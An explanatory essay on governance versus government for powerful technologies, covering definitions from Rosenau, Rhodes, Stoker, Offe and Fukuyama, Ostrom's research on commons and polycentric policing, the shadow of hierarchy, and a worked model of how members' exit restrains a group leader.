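# Governance versus Government: Distributing Decisions over Powerful Technologies

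## What separates governance from government

Government is rule by bodies that hold formal authority and can back their decisions with force, such as parliaments, ministries, courts and police. Governance is the wider set of arrangements through which people make rules, monitor compliance and respond to violations, with or without a government. Scholars of international relations and public administration worked out the distinction mainly in the 1980s and 1990s. The distinction matters for powerful technologies such as nuclear energy, synthetic DNA and artificial intelligence because people disagree about whether they should be managed by one central authority or by many public and private decision-makers who check one another.

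A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain must apply to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which judges whether it is safe and effective. If the agency refuses, the company may not sell the medicine, and managers who sell it anyway risk prison. The engineers who write technical standards for the internet have no such power. They meet in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join, argue over a draft until they reach what they call rough consensus, and then publish it. Nobody has to use the standard, but manufacturers adopt it because equipment that doesn't follow it may fail to exchange data with other equipment.

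### Four accounts of governance

Many later writers start from the distinction that the American political scientist James Rosenau drew in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics* (1992). In his account, government and governance are both purposeful systems of rule. Government rests on formal authority and on police powers that make sure policy takes effect, while governance rests on shared goals, which may or may not come from legal duties, and need not rely on the police to overcome defiance. Because officials and citizens can share goals too, Rosenau treated government as one part of governance. He also distinguished governance from mere order, describing it as "order plus intentionality". Buyers and sellers who haggle create order when they produce a stable market price that none of them intended. The market's rulebook and the officials who look for cheating are examples of governance.

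Rosenau therefore argued that governance works only if the majority, or "the most powerful of those it affects", accept it, whereas governments can function against widespread opposition. He concluded that governance is always effective, because people still call an ineffective government a government, though a weak one, while ineffective governance is simply disorder.

Under the words in brackets, rules that suit a few large companies and burden everyone else would count as governance. And if governance is effective by definition, nobody can ask whether a given example works, so anyone who wants to test the claims for distributed decision-making has to drop that part of the definition. The line between consent and force is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Rosenau mentions East Germany, where laws and police kept people from leaving. That order still needed their acquiescence,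 and it collapsed within weeks in the autumn of 1989 once enough families had each decided to go. Private standards, meanwhile, often depend on state enforcement, since a customer can sue a supplier who breaks a contractual promise to meet one.

In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of prominent international figures, defined governance as all the ways in which people and organisations, whether official or private, "manage their common affairs" (reproduced in Weiss, 2000, *Governance, good governance and global governance*). The Commission called governance a continuing process that accommodates conflicting interests, and included informal arrangements as well as institutions with the power to enforce compliance. Unlike Rosenau's definition, in which participants share goals, the Commission's covers participants who may want quite different things but still need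 an arrangement. This seems the better starting point for technologies, because rival states or companies may have little in common beyond a wish to avoid disaster.

Both definitions fit a parliament and a neighbourhood watch equally well. In *The New Governance* (1996), the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes proposed a narrower one. He counted at least six uses of the word "governance", including corporate governance, the minimal state and the "good governance" that lenders expected of borrowing countries, and settled on self-organising networks that link organisations. He had Britain in mind, where central government had sold off or contracted out services and passed functions to agencies and to the European Union. Officials who wanted results now had to bargain with councils, firms and charities that they could not simply command. Networks became a way of coordinating people alongside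 markets, which work through prices, and hierarchies, which work through orders. Rhodes's definition adds a mechanism that the wider ones lack, but it leaves out much that others call governance.

Gerry Stoker, in *Governance as theory* (2018), an article that first appeared in 1998, began from the usual meaning of government in Anglo-American theory, the formal institutions of the state with their monopoly of legitimate coercive power. He then set out five propositions about governance and attached a difficulty to each:

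1. Institutions and people from outside government take part as well as those inside it. The public, however, still judges decisions by ideas of legitimacy that belong to government alone.
2. The boundaries of responsibility blur, which makes it easier to shift blame.
3. Organisations that act together depend on one another's resources, so no one of them can command the rest, and what they do has consequences that none intended.
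4. Networks of participants govern themselves. It is then unclear to whom they answer.
5. Things get done without the government's power to command, through softer tools for steering, and the steering can fail.

Rhodes describes how networks coordinate, and Stoker asks what a society loses when they do. Weiss corrects this emphasis on networks by pointing out that governments remain the primary agents, because their policies largely determine the incentives of companies and voluntary bodies.

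### Five powers that different bodies can hold

Someone could accept every one of these accounts and still not know who decides what. With a technology, "control" covers at least five powers:

- **Setting rules:** writing the general standard, such as what evidence of safety a medicine needs.
- **Deciding cases:** applying the standard to one applicant, one product or one alleged breach.
- **Monitoring:** finding out what people are actually doing.
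- **Enforcing:** imposing a cost on those who break the rules, or stopping them.
- **Holding the technology itself:** possessing the material, the machines, the code or the know-how.

Most of this list has precedents. *International Organizations* (Karns and Mingst, 2004) assigns bodies such as the United Nations functions that include gathering information, drafting binding treaties, monitoring compliance, settling disputes and taking enforcement measures. Possession needs its own entry because its holder can act without first getting agreement. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus in its freezer can release it even if the rules forbid it.

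Each power may be centralised or distributed independently of the others. It is centralised if one body holds it, and distributed if several bodies, none subordinate to another, share or divide it. A power held by a ministry with forty branch offices is therefore still centralised. An arrangement is polycentric if it has several largely independent centres of decision that take account of one another and operate under some common rules. Ten agencies that ignore one another are not polycentric, even if power is distributed among them. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the term in 1961 for American metropolitan areas, where many separate local governments compete, make contracts with each other and take disputes to common courts.

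Engineers use some of the same words to describe the shape of a network. In *Decentralisation*, Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021) use a classification from 1964. In a centralised network, every computer connects to one hub, and if the hub fails nobody can communicate. A decentralised network is a hierarchy of such hubs, so losing a few breaks it into separate pieces. In a distributed network, every computer has roughly the same number of connections, and if a few drop out the rest can still reach one another. Bodó and colleagues warn against reading these diagrams as pictures of political power.

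Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, runs on thousands of computers that each hold a full copy of the ledger, check new entries and reject any that break the rules. But somebody has to maintain the software and settle arguments about changing it. Bodó and colleagues point out that in distributed networks this job often falls to closed or hierarchical groups, or to charismatic leaders. Dissenters can "fork" the network, splitting off to run a new one under different rules, but a new network is costly to set up and few forks succeed. Owners of the computers that add entries to the ledger also gain an advantage where electricity is cheap, so influence can gather in a few places even though the design has no centre.

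| Power | A medicine in Britain | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Parliament and ministers | A small group of software maintainers, whose changes users may refuse |
| Deciding cases | The MHRA | Each computer with a full copy, by the same automatic test |
| Monitoring | MHRA inspectors, together with the manufacturers, doctors and patients who report side effects | Each computer with a full copy |
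| Enforcing | MHRA investigators and the criminal courts | Each computer with a full copy, by rejecting invalid entries |
| Holding the technology | Private manufacturers | Anyone who runs the software |

Control over medicines is only partly centralised, even under state licensing. One agency decides whether to license each product, but private firms own the factories, and much of the warning when something goes wrong comes from thousands of doctors.

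Powers can also be distributed inside a government. Under a separation of powers, a legislature makes the law, courts apply it to cases and an executive carries it out. Federalism divides authority by territory or by task. In Germany, the federal parliament passes most of the important laws, and the sixteen states administer most of them. Both arrangements are still fully government, backed by police. Private governance can be highly centralised. Apple, which is not a state, writes the rules of its App Store, reviews the apps that developers submit and removes those that break the rules. The word "governance" therefore does not imply that there is no state or that power is shared. Whether people can keep rules without a central ruler is a separate, empirical question, and the best-known evidence on it comes from Elinor Ostrom's field studies of fishers and farmers.

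### Global governance without a world government

Global governance does not include a government, because none exists above states. Many scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no authority above states can direct them by force. Anarchy in this sense still allows many rules. Karns and Mingst insist that global governance "is not global government" and describe it as a collection of treaties, non-binding norms, organisations of states, and private bodies that campaign, monitor or deliver aid. States concluded 3,666 new multilateral treaties between 1951 and 1995, and by 2003 there were about 238 intergovernmental organisations.

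These organisations mostly lack the power to enforce their decisions. Karns and Mingst observe that, apart from special cases such as the European Union, most of what these bodies issue amounts to recommendations. In trade disputes, the power to decide is entirely separate from the power to enforce. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can find that a country has broken the rules, but the WTO collects no fine. Instead, it authorises the government that won the case to raise tariffs against the loser, which is a serious threat from a large economy but a weak one from a small economy.

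States nevertheless keep many of their commitments. Karns and Mingst cite research by Abram and Antonia Chayes, who held that fear of sanctions explains little of this compliance and that interests, efficiency and norms explain more. In their view, states that fall short often lack the capacity to comply or face an ambiguous text. This supports the idea that governance rests on acceptance, but less strongly than it seems to, because states tend to sign treaties they already mean to keep.

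A world government, by contrast, would be a single body with formal authority over states and the force to make them obey. Immanuel Kant gave the classic objection in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred separate states, even under a standing threat of war, to a single power that had absorbed the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" that first destroys the seeds of good and then decays into anarchy. He proposed instead a league of free states that would keep the peace among its members without power to coerce them. Yet he granted in the same essay that reason points towards a world republic, and he offered the league as a substitute because states would refuse to give up their sovereignty.

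Kant's point about territory is weaker now than in 1795, when most orders travelled by horse or ship. The fear of despotism does not depend on distance, since the subjects of a universal state would have no neighbouring country to flee to and no outside power to restrain their rulers. But a member can ignore the league whenever the stakes are high enough. In *Globalization and Governance*, Rosenau (2003) came close to conceding this weakness for the environment. He described global governance as "highly disaggregated" and barely coordinated, and thought its prospects of achieving environmental sustainability bleak. That is hard to square with his earlier view that governance is effective by definition.

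### Is the word too vague to be useful?

Use of the word "governance" grew quickly around 2000, but its meaning remained unsettled. Kitthananan's *Conceptualising Governance* reports that a search for the word in a social science index found 1,774 articles from 1986 to 1998 and 1,855 from 1999 to 2001. Weiss listed eight institutional definitions. For the World Bank, governance meant the manner in which those in power manage a country's economic and social resources. For Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, "good governance" meant human rights, the rule of law, stronger democracy and capable administration. A politician who calls for better governance of a technology could mean either of these, or a network of the kind Rhodes described, or could have no specific meaning in mind.

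In his 2008 essay *Governance*, the German political sociologist Claus Offe suspected that the term was an "empty signifier", a word used without any stable meaning. Ministers govern, but English has no verb for what participants in governance do. Like "globalisation", the word describes something that happens without anyone doing it, so nobody is answerable for it. It also has no clear opposite, in the way that a government has an opposition. This led to Offe's political complaint that writers on governance describe people cooperating, learning and solving problems together, but seldom ask who was included because they could block the outcome, or who bore the burden of the solution. He called this a blindness to questions of power and distribution. He also adopted the political scientist Tanja Börzel's argument that self-regulation can make up for a weak state only as long as the state could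 credibly step in and do the job itself, a threat political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy".

Offe proposed narrowing "governance" to exclude ordinary market exchange and the core business of the state, such as the work of customs offices and district courts. This would make the concept tidier but awkward to apply to technologies, because the same medicine passes through a private factory, a licensing agency and possibly a criminal court, and the question is how those fit together.

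Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) uses the word in almost the opposite sense, to mean "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. He complained that political scientists study the institutions that limit power and neglect the state, which accumulates and uses it. He proposed judging a state's executive by its capacity and autonomy. Capacity means resources and trained staff, and one can estimate it from the taxes a state collects or the education of its officials. He also suggested rating a government higher if it can regulate pharmaceuticals. Autonomy means how far officials may shape their own tasks instead of following orders. Capacity matters to the case for many decision-makers, because even ten regulators cannot act as a check on anyone if none has the staff to read an application.

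The five powers address the complaint about grammar fairly well, because each is a verb that needs a subject. Somebody sets the rule and somebody inspects, and if nobody can be named, that is a finding about the arrangement. They address Fukuyama's point only if we also record what staff, money and knowledge each holder has. An inspectorate with a legal right to enter a laboratory cannot monitor it effectively if nobody on its staff understands the equipment.

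Offe's criticism is mostly right about power and distribution. A list of who holds which powers does not show who bears the burdens, or who was strong enough to shape the list. A company may hold none of the first four powers and still get its way by threatening to leave the talks. The list also does not show the shadow of hierarchy. Two industries might regulate themselves through identical committees, one because its members accept the rules and the other because a minister has promised a law if self-regulation fails. Telling them apart requires looking at what happens when somebody refuses to comply.

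## How rules are kept without a central ruler

When two fishing boats share a bay that no government regulates, nobody can arrest a captain who takes too many fish. The captains may still agree on a limit and keep to it, since each depends on the other's restraint next season. Their cooperation depends on what a captain gains by cheating, how likely the other is to notice, and how long both expect to keep fishing there.

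### When cheating once doesn't pay

Suppose each captain earns £3,000 a season if both keep to the limit and £1,000 if neither does. If only one breaks it, the cheat earns £5,000 and the other earns nothing. In a single season, each captain does better by cheating, earning £5,000 instead of £3,000 if the other keeps to the limit, and £1,000 instead of nothing if the other cheats. Both therefore cheat and earn £1,000 each, although both could have had £3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

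The sum changes if the captains expect to meet again. Say that after every season there is a 90% chance of another one, and that each captain will keep to the limit until the other breaks it and then overfish for good. A captain who cheats gains £2,000 once. In each later season she earns £1,000 instead of £3,000, so she loses £2,000 every time. If p is the chance of another season, she can expect p/(1 − p) more of them, which is nine when p is 0.9. Cheating fails to pay whenever

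gain from cheating once < p/(1 − p) × loss in each later season.

Cheating would gain her £2,000 but lose her an expected £18,000, so she keeps to the limit. If p were one third, she could expect only half a season more, and her expected loss would be £1,000, so she would cheat. The gain and the expected loss are equal when p is one half.

The agreement can fail even when p is high if breaches go unnoticed. Catches vary with the weather, so the other captain may blame a poor season on bad luck. If he recognises only one breach in ten, the expected loss from a single breach falls to £1,800, which is less than the gain. The agreement can also fail if the gain is large enough. Even certain detection wouldn't deter a captain who could make an extra £20,000 from one night of illegal fishing.

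Repeated dealings make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it. If each captain expects the other to overfish, overfishing remains the best reply every season. The captains need a way to settle on a limit and to believe that each will keep it.

Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker studied this problem in the laboratory. Eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. Theory predicted that a group of self-interested players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared investment, though the group would have earned the most by putting in 36. Groups that could not talk put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk face to face, they earned far more, although nothing bound them to their promises. Players who could fine each other but not talk spent so much on fines that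 they wasted most of the benefit. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the highest possible return.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests. In five villages the participants could talk. In five others the experimenters imposed the ideal harvesting limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could only talk. Weak enforcement from outside can evidently be worse than none, though the experiment doesn't show how well a strictly enforced rule would have worked.

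### Watching, small fines and exclusion

The captains in the example punish a single breach by giving up on cooperation for good. Ostrom and her colleagues collected dozens of field studies of fisheries and irrigation systems and found no group that did this. Permanent punishment would be a poor rule for real people, since a captain who misread a chart could end the agreement for everyone. Groups that last usually start with a mild penalty, such as a rebuke or a token fine, and raise it if the offender carries on.

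Communities that enforce their own rules can make it easy for members to monitor one another. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time. This saves water and lets everyone see who is taking it. A farmer waiting for her turn has a good reason to check that her neighbour closes his gate on time.

Through reputation, people who weren't harmed by a breach can also punish it. A captain known for cheating may find nobody willing to share equipment with him in the next harbour either. But this works only if news of the cheating spreads and is accurate. Exclusion is more direct. An irrigation association can shut off a member's water, and a payment network can disconnect a shop. Exclusion works only if the group controls something the offender needs and can withhold it without cutting off everybody else.

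Technical standards often need no punishment to keep them in use. Once most people use one, as with the internet standards described earlier, nobody gains by using something else. Driving on the left in Britain works the same way. A speed limit is different, because a driver in a hurry gains by breaking it while others keep to it. Rules for dangerous technologies include both kinds. Laboratories will readily adopt a common format for reporting accidents, but a ban on a profitable experiment is more like a speed limit, because a laboratory can still profit by breaking it when other laboratories support it.

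### Many governments in one city

In the mid-twentieth century, many reformers wanted to merge the dozens of local governments in each large American metropolitan area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) described the prevailing view of the existing arrangement as an "organized chaos" and of the ideal as a single dominant centre, also called "Gargantua". They proposed instead that the many governments might work together as a polycentric system.

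*Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972) restates three conditions under which a polycentric system was expected to be efficient. Each unit of government has to match the area that its service affects, so a neighbourhood might run its own street patrols while a larger body manages the river. Units have to cooperate where joint work benefits them all. There must also be another way to settle disputes that the units cannot settle themselves.

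He also admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general system of rules that the units operate under. Laws, he wrote, are "never self-generating, self-determining nor self-enforcing", and every social order depends on somebody being able to impose sanctions. In a polycentric system no single office has the final monopoly of force, so officials who enforce the law are also subject to it. The theory is therefore about dividing coercive power and doesn't show that people can do without it.

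In 1973 a national commission recommended abolishing every American police department with fewer than ten full-time officers. Elinor Ostrom's *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* examined the case for merging small departments and found that an influential presidential task force had backed its 1967 call for consolidation with little more than lists of how many officers each department employed.

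From 1970, she and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area, some served by small police departments and others by large ones. Her account of the method, *Multi-Mode Measures* (1975), lists the questions they put to random samples of residents: whether anyone in the household had been a victim of crime; if so, how fast the police had come and what they had done; and whether the respondent knew anyone the police had mistreated. Later studies added officers' ratings of the departments and the proportion of reported crimes that ended in an arrest. The researchers began in Indianapolis and went on to Chicago and St Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Small departments did as well as large ones or better across the whole range of measures.

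Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared Chicago's police with the departments of two small, mainly Black suburbs, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights. East Chicago Heights had five full-time and four part-time officers. Chicago spent 14 times as much per resident on policing similar neighbourhoods, but its police performed no better.

Critics doubted whether residents could judge a public service. Ostrom tested this by measuring potholes in Indianapolis with a yardstick, while her team asked 326 residents about their roads and street lighting. Residents' descriptions of their street's roughness closely matched the physical measurements. Their answers about lighting matched less well and were most accurate near their own homes. These results make the police surveys more credible, at least where the questions were specific.

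A later survey of 80 metropolitan areas found that separate departments rarely duplicated each other's services. Areas with many patrol forces were more efficient, and so were areas where only a few agencies provided radio communications and crime laboratories. This supports the theory's prediction that small units suit some tasks and large units suit others.

Matching neighbourhoods is a weaker method than assigning them to departments at random, because residents of a small suburb may differ from their neighbours in the city in ways the researchers didn't measure. Conditions have also changed. *Community Policing on American Indian Reservations* notes later research on barriers to community policing, such as dependence on federal money and the militarisation of the police. All these departments also worked under state law and state courts, so the studies support distributing the delivery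 of a service among many bodies that share a legal system, but they don't show that rules hold without a shared legal system.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

Stronger evidence about rule-keeping comes from people who share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or forest. It is hard to exclude people from such a resource, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin it unless a government took charge or somebody owned it privately.

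Elinor Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common. She and her colleagues found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, but none was reliably associated with success. She therefore looked for more general features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and described eight of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

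In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked Ostrom's design principles against later research. They split three of the principles in two and coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals in the table differ from row to row.

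| Principle | What it prevents | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear membership | Outsiders taking what members have saved | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. Clear limits of the resource | Disputes about what the rules cover | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions | Rules that are wasteful or unworkable on the spot | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | Some members living off the work of others | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
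| 3. Users take part in changing the rules | Rules that ignore what users know, or that users reject | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitoring | Cheating that nobody notices | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Guards who look away | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Minor breaches turning into feuds, or repeated ones going unpunished | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
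| 6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Quarrels that destroy cooperation | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside authorities accept users' right to make rules | Officials overturning an arrangement that works | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Several layers of organisation | Neighbouring groups damaging one another's part of a larger system | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Monitors who answer to the users show the clearest association with success. In one Nepalese forest, villagers hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In another, Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, villagers didn't supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. The municipality had also banned all harvesting there, including the leaf litter that villagers traditionally gathered for animal bedding, and few people complied.

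Layered organisation has the weakest support, and its association with success falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Support for recognition by outside authorities is nearly as weak. These are the two principles that concern how a group fits into something larger, so an international arrangement would depend heavily on them.

Cox and colleagues also rated how well 91 studies supported the principles, on a scale from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence. An earlier version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), had covered 112 studies.

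The review has limitations that the table does not show. It relied on cases that other researchers had chosen to write about, and on their judgements of what counted as success. Two coders independently rated each study, but not each case. All three reviewers worked at Ostrom's university, and she commented on a draft, although they took precautions such as using the lower score when the two coders disagreed. Communities can also adopt a principle in response to the condition of their resource. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that Indian villages with forest guards tended to have forests in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards once a forest is in poor condition.

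Critics have added conditions that the principles leave out. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups could set up such arrangements because they were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". Outside markets can weaken that dependence, since someone who can earn a living elsewhere has less to fear from losing her neighbours' goodwill. In a study of 48 irrigation systems in south India, Pranab Bardhan found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets.

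Later work suggests that the principles matter more in some settings than in others. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined 69 cases in 2016 and found that the importance of several principles depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered more for resources that move, such as fish, and monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water. In a 2014 reassessment, Eduardo Araral argued that Ostrom's findings hold for small, locally governed resources, but that the older pessimism about shared resources remains largely right for national and global ones. Cox and colleagues had not analysed large systems, but they thought it plausible that some principles, such as sharing costs fairly and settling disputes, would carry over to them.

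### The shadow of hierarchy

Many of the successful groups had a government in the background. Irrigation communities in northern New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in local courts more than a century ago. In California, water companies and cities that were pumping too much groundwater met in a voluntary association, but they also took each other to court and asked the legislature for a special district to refill the basin. They wrote many of their own rules but could turn to a judge if negotiations failed.

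In the 1990s, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote about negotiations in the "shadow of hierarchy", where the state could step in. Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl developed the idea in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), which discusses how the threat of unwelcome legislation can push companies to regulate themselves.

Suppose an industry expects to lose £10 million under a new law but only £4 million under a voluntary code that would satisfy ministers. It should prefer the code if it thinks the law would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of passing. If the threat fades because an election changes the government or parliament runs out of time, the same code becomes a bad bargain. Each company would also prefer to ignore the code while its competitors pay to follow it. The industry therefore needs a way to discipline its members, or ministers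 must be ready to intervene even when only a few companies break the code.

By the same sum, a weak government frightens companies least, because they would put the chance of an effective law well below 40%.

### What replaces the threat between states

No world parliament can threaten states with legislation if their voluntary agreement fails, but other pressures can substitute for that threat. When one state breaks an agreement, another can stop complying too, or withhold trade, technology or military help. A powerful state can pressure a weaker one much as a ministry pressures an industry. A government's own courts and voters may also hold it to its commitments.

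Retaliating in kind is especially awkward when an agreement restricts something dangerous. If one state resumes forbidden work on a pathogen, a rival that punishes it by doing the same adds a second danger for everyone, including itself. The captains face a milder form of this problem, since one who retaliates by overfishing also damages the stock. States therefore need a penalty unrelated to the danger, such as losing access to a market, and other states must be willing to bear part of the cost.

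Elinor Ostrom extended her own work to the large-scale problem of climate change. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she argued that nobody should wait for a single global treaty before acting. Households, cities, regions and countries all cause emissions, and many of them gain something locally by cutting them, such as lower fuel bills or cleaner air. Their efforts can also build trust and show which policies work. She didn't oppose a treaty, and she acknowledged difficulties with action at many levels. For example, factories may move to places with laxer rules, and some participants will claim credit for reductions they haven't made.

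The argument is persuasive about why some people act early, but less so about whether their actions will add up to enough. A city that insulates its buildings keeps the savings on heating, but it can't exclude anyone from the benefit to the climate. Once it has made the emissions cuts that pay for themselves, it has the same reason as everyone else to leave the rest to others. Neither local action nor negotiations for a global treaty have stopped global emissions from rising since 2010, though the rise doesn't show how much higher emissions would have been without local action.

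Climate is also an easier case than some technologies because each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided helps a little, even if others keep emitting. An agreement that covers nine of the ten laboratories able to make a dangerous virus, however, may achieve much less than nine tenths of its purpose.

### Which conditions hold for powerful technologies

Farmers can see who has opened an irrigation gate. Some technologies are nearly as visible. Seismometers in other countries can record a large underground nuclear explosion, for example. Training the most capable AI models takes large data centres that are hard to hide, but an observer outside the building can't tell what the computers are doing. Work on a virus may need only one ordinary-looking laboratory. Where behaviour is this hard to see, members have to let inspectors in, and they may refuse for fear of revealing military or commercial secrets.

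Clear membership is realistic as long as a technology needs rare materials, expensive equipment or unusual skills. The few states or companies that have them can know each other and notice when another joins. Membership becomes unclear when someone publishes the crucial part, such as a DNA sequence or the files of an AI model. Anyone can then copy it, and the original group can't restore the boundary by expelling a member.

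Repeated contact is easier to find. Governments deal with each other for decades over trade, borders and security, and large companies share customers, suppliers and regulators, so they have plenty of future cooperation to lose. But a state that expects a new weapon to give it a lasting advantage over its rivals is like the captain offered an extra £20,000 for one night's fishing, and a terrorist who plans a single attack expects no future dealings.

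Graduated sanctions work only if the group can survive the first offence and learn from it. An overfished bay can often recover if the fishing captains notice in time. If a single breach could cause irreversible harm, the captains could not start with a mild rebuke and would have to prevent the breach instead.

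## Whether spreading authority makes it more democratic

People can follow a rule without having helped to make it, so whether a distributed arrangement is more democratic is a separate question from whether people follow its rules. Supporters who call it more democratic usually mean one of three things: the people a decision affects get more say in it (participation), nobody can impose their will on others unchecked (non-domination), or rulers have to answer to the people they rule, who can remove them if the answer is bad (accountability).

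An arrangement can meet any one of these standards and fail the others. Three generals who must all sign an order check one another, but the public didn't choose them and can't remove them. A president who faces an election every five years is accountable, yet may do as she likes between elections. Everybody has a say in a referendum, but a majority can use one to strip a minority of its rights.

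### Who gets a say

Suppose a hundred people disagree about whether drones may deliver parcels at night. Fifty-five are in favour and forty-five against, so a single decision satisfies fifty-five. Now suppose they live in two districts of fifty, with forty supporters in one and fifteen in the other, and each district decides for itself. The first allows the flights, the second bans them, and seventy-five people get what they want. Each vote also counts for more, because only fifty people vote on each decision.

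This works only if the drones stay in their own district. If flights from the first district wake people in the second, opponents there live with a decision they had no vote on. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren made it a condition of their theory that each unit of government should match the area its service affects. For a virus that could spread everywhere, that unit would have to cover the whole world. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a similar point in his 2023 speech *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, saying there are "very few problems anymore that are the size of France or Virginia". He wanted governance that is both very large and very small.

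Distributing authority also gives people more places to speak, which favours those who can afford to attend them all. A company with forty policy staff can send two people to each of twenty committees. A patients' charity with one policy officer can follow one or two properly, and may hear about the others only after they have finished. With a single authority, the charity would at least know where decisions were being made. Attendance at AI bodies is similarly unequal, and well-funded participants can also choose the forum that suits them.

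The geographer Erik Swyngedouw called governance beyond the state Janus-faced, because it can bring in new participants while leaving unclear who is entitled to take part and whom they represent. Inviting "stakeholders" doesn't settle either question. Participation grows only if somebody decides which affected people need to be included and pays for those who couldn't otherwise take part.

### Shared consent and separate domains

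Several bodies can hold authority in two different ways. If all of them must agree before something happens, each can stop the others. For example, an agency that wants to imprison a manager has to convince a court. If each body instead rules its own territory alone, each resident is still subject to a single body that the others cannot stop.

Requiring several bodies to consent protects against domination, but it favours the status quo. If five bodies must all agree to close a leaking laboratory, its owner needs the support of only one to keep it open. A rule that lets any one of the five order a closure favours closure instead. The bodies may also collude, or depend on the same company for money and information. Whether a single central body would be easier to seize is a separate question, part of the security case for distribution.

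With separate domains, residents put pressure on their rulers mainly through their ability to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit, and distinguished it from voice, which is complaint and protest by people who stay. People can leave without holding a meeting or winning a majority, but this puts pressure on a ruler only if the ruler minds losing them.

### How the threat of leaving restrains a leader

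Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, modeled this idea mathematically. People can work alone or join a group with one leader. Every group pays the same fee each round, whatever its size, and its members split the fee equally, so joining saves money. But the leader, who makes decisions for the members, can use that position to take something from them. Nobody can leave during a term, which lasts several rounds, but a member whom the leader has cheated may leave when it ends.

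| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of people in the group, including the leader | To be worked out |
| κ (kappa) | Fixed fee that the group pays each round | £100 |
| ℓ | What each member other than the leader loses per round by giving up control | £60 |
| d | What the leader can take from one member per round | £2 |
| L | Number of rounds in a term | 5 |
| δ (delta) | Chance, after each round, that there will be another | 0.9 |
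| α (alpha) | Chance that a cheated member finds out and leaves when the term ends | 0.5 |

Someone who works alone pays the whole £100. In a group of two, the member who isn't the leader pays £50 and loses another £60 by giving up control, which is worse than staying alone. In a group of three, the fee falls to £33.33 and the total cost to £93.33, so joining pays. In general, it pays if

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ),

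which here is 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three people.

The upper limit comes from the leader's side. In a group of six, she pays £16.67 a round. If one member leaves, she pays £20, which is £3.33 more in every later round. In a group of seven, losing a member costs her only £2.38 a round. In general, this loss is κ/[m(m − 1)], which shrinks quickly as the group grows. Members therefore save more in a larger group, but each of them matters less to the leader.

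By cheating one member from the start of a term, the leader gains £2 a round for five rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game stops early, this is worth £8.19. Against it she must set a 50% chance that the member leaves, and a loss that begins only if the game lasts beyond the term. In a group of six the expected loss is £9.84, so honesty pays. In a group of seven it is £7.03, so cheating pays. The model assumes that nobody takes the departed member's place. The leader stays honest only if

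m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / [d(1 − δ^L)].

The right-hand side is about 36. A group of six fits, since six times five is 30, but a group of seven doesn't, since seven times six is 42. Groups must therefore have between three and six people, so thirty people need between five and ten leaders. If terms last ten rounds, the leader can take money for longer before anyone can leave, and the maximum group size falls to four. With terms of twenty rounds, the maximum is two, which is below the minimum of three, so no group is both honest and worth joining.

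The model therefore gives a reason for having many centres even when there is only one service to provide, because individual departures could not keep a single leader of all thirty people honest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe which arrangements are possible and do not predict that people will choose them.

Members may prefer a large group with a cheating leader to a small honest one. In the example, an honest group of six costs each member £76.67 a round. A single group of thirty whose leader cheats everybody costs each member only £65.33, because so many people share the fee. Someone who cared only about money would join the large group.

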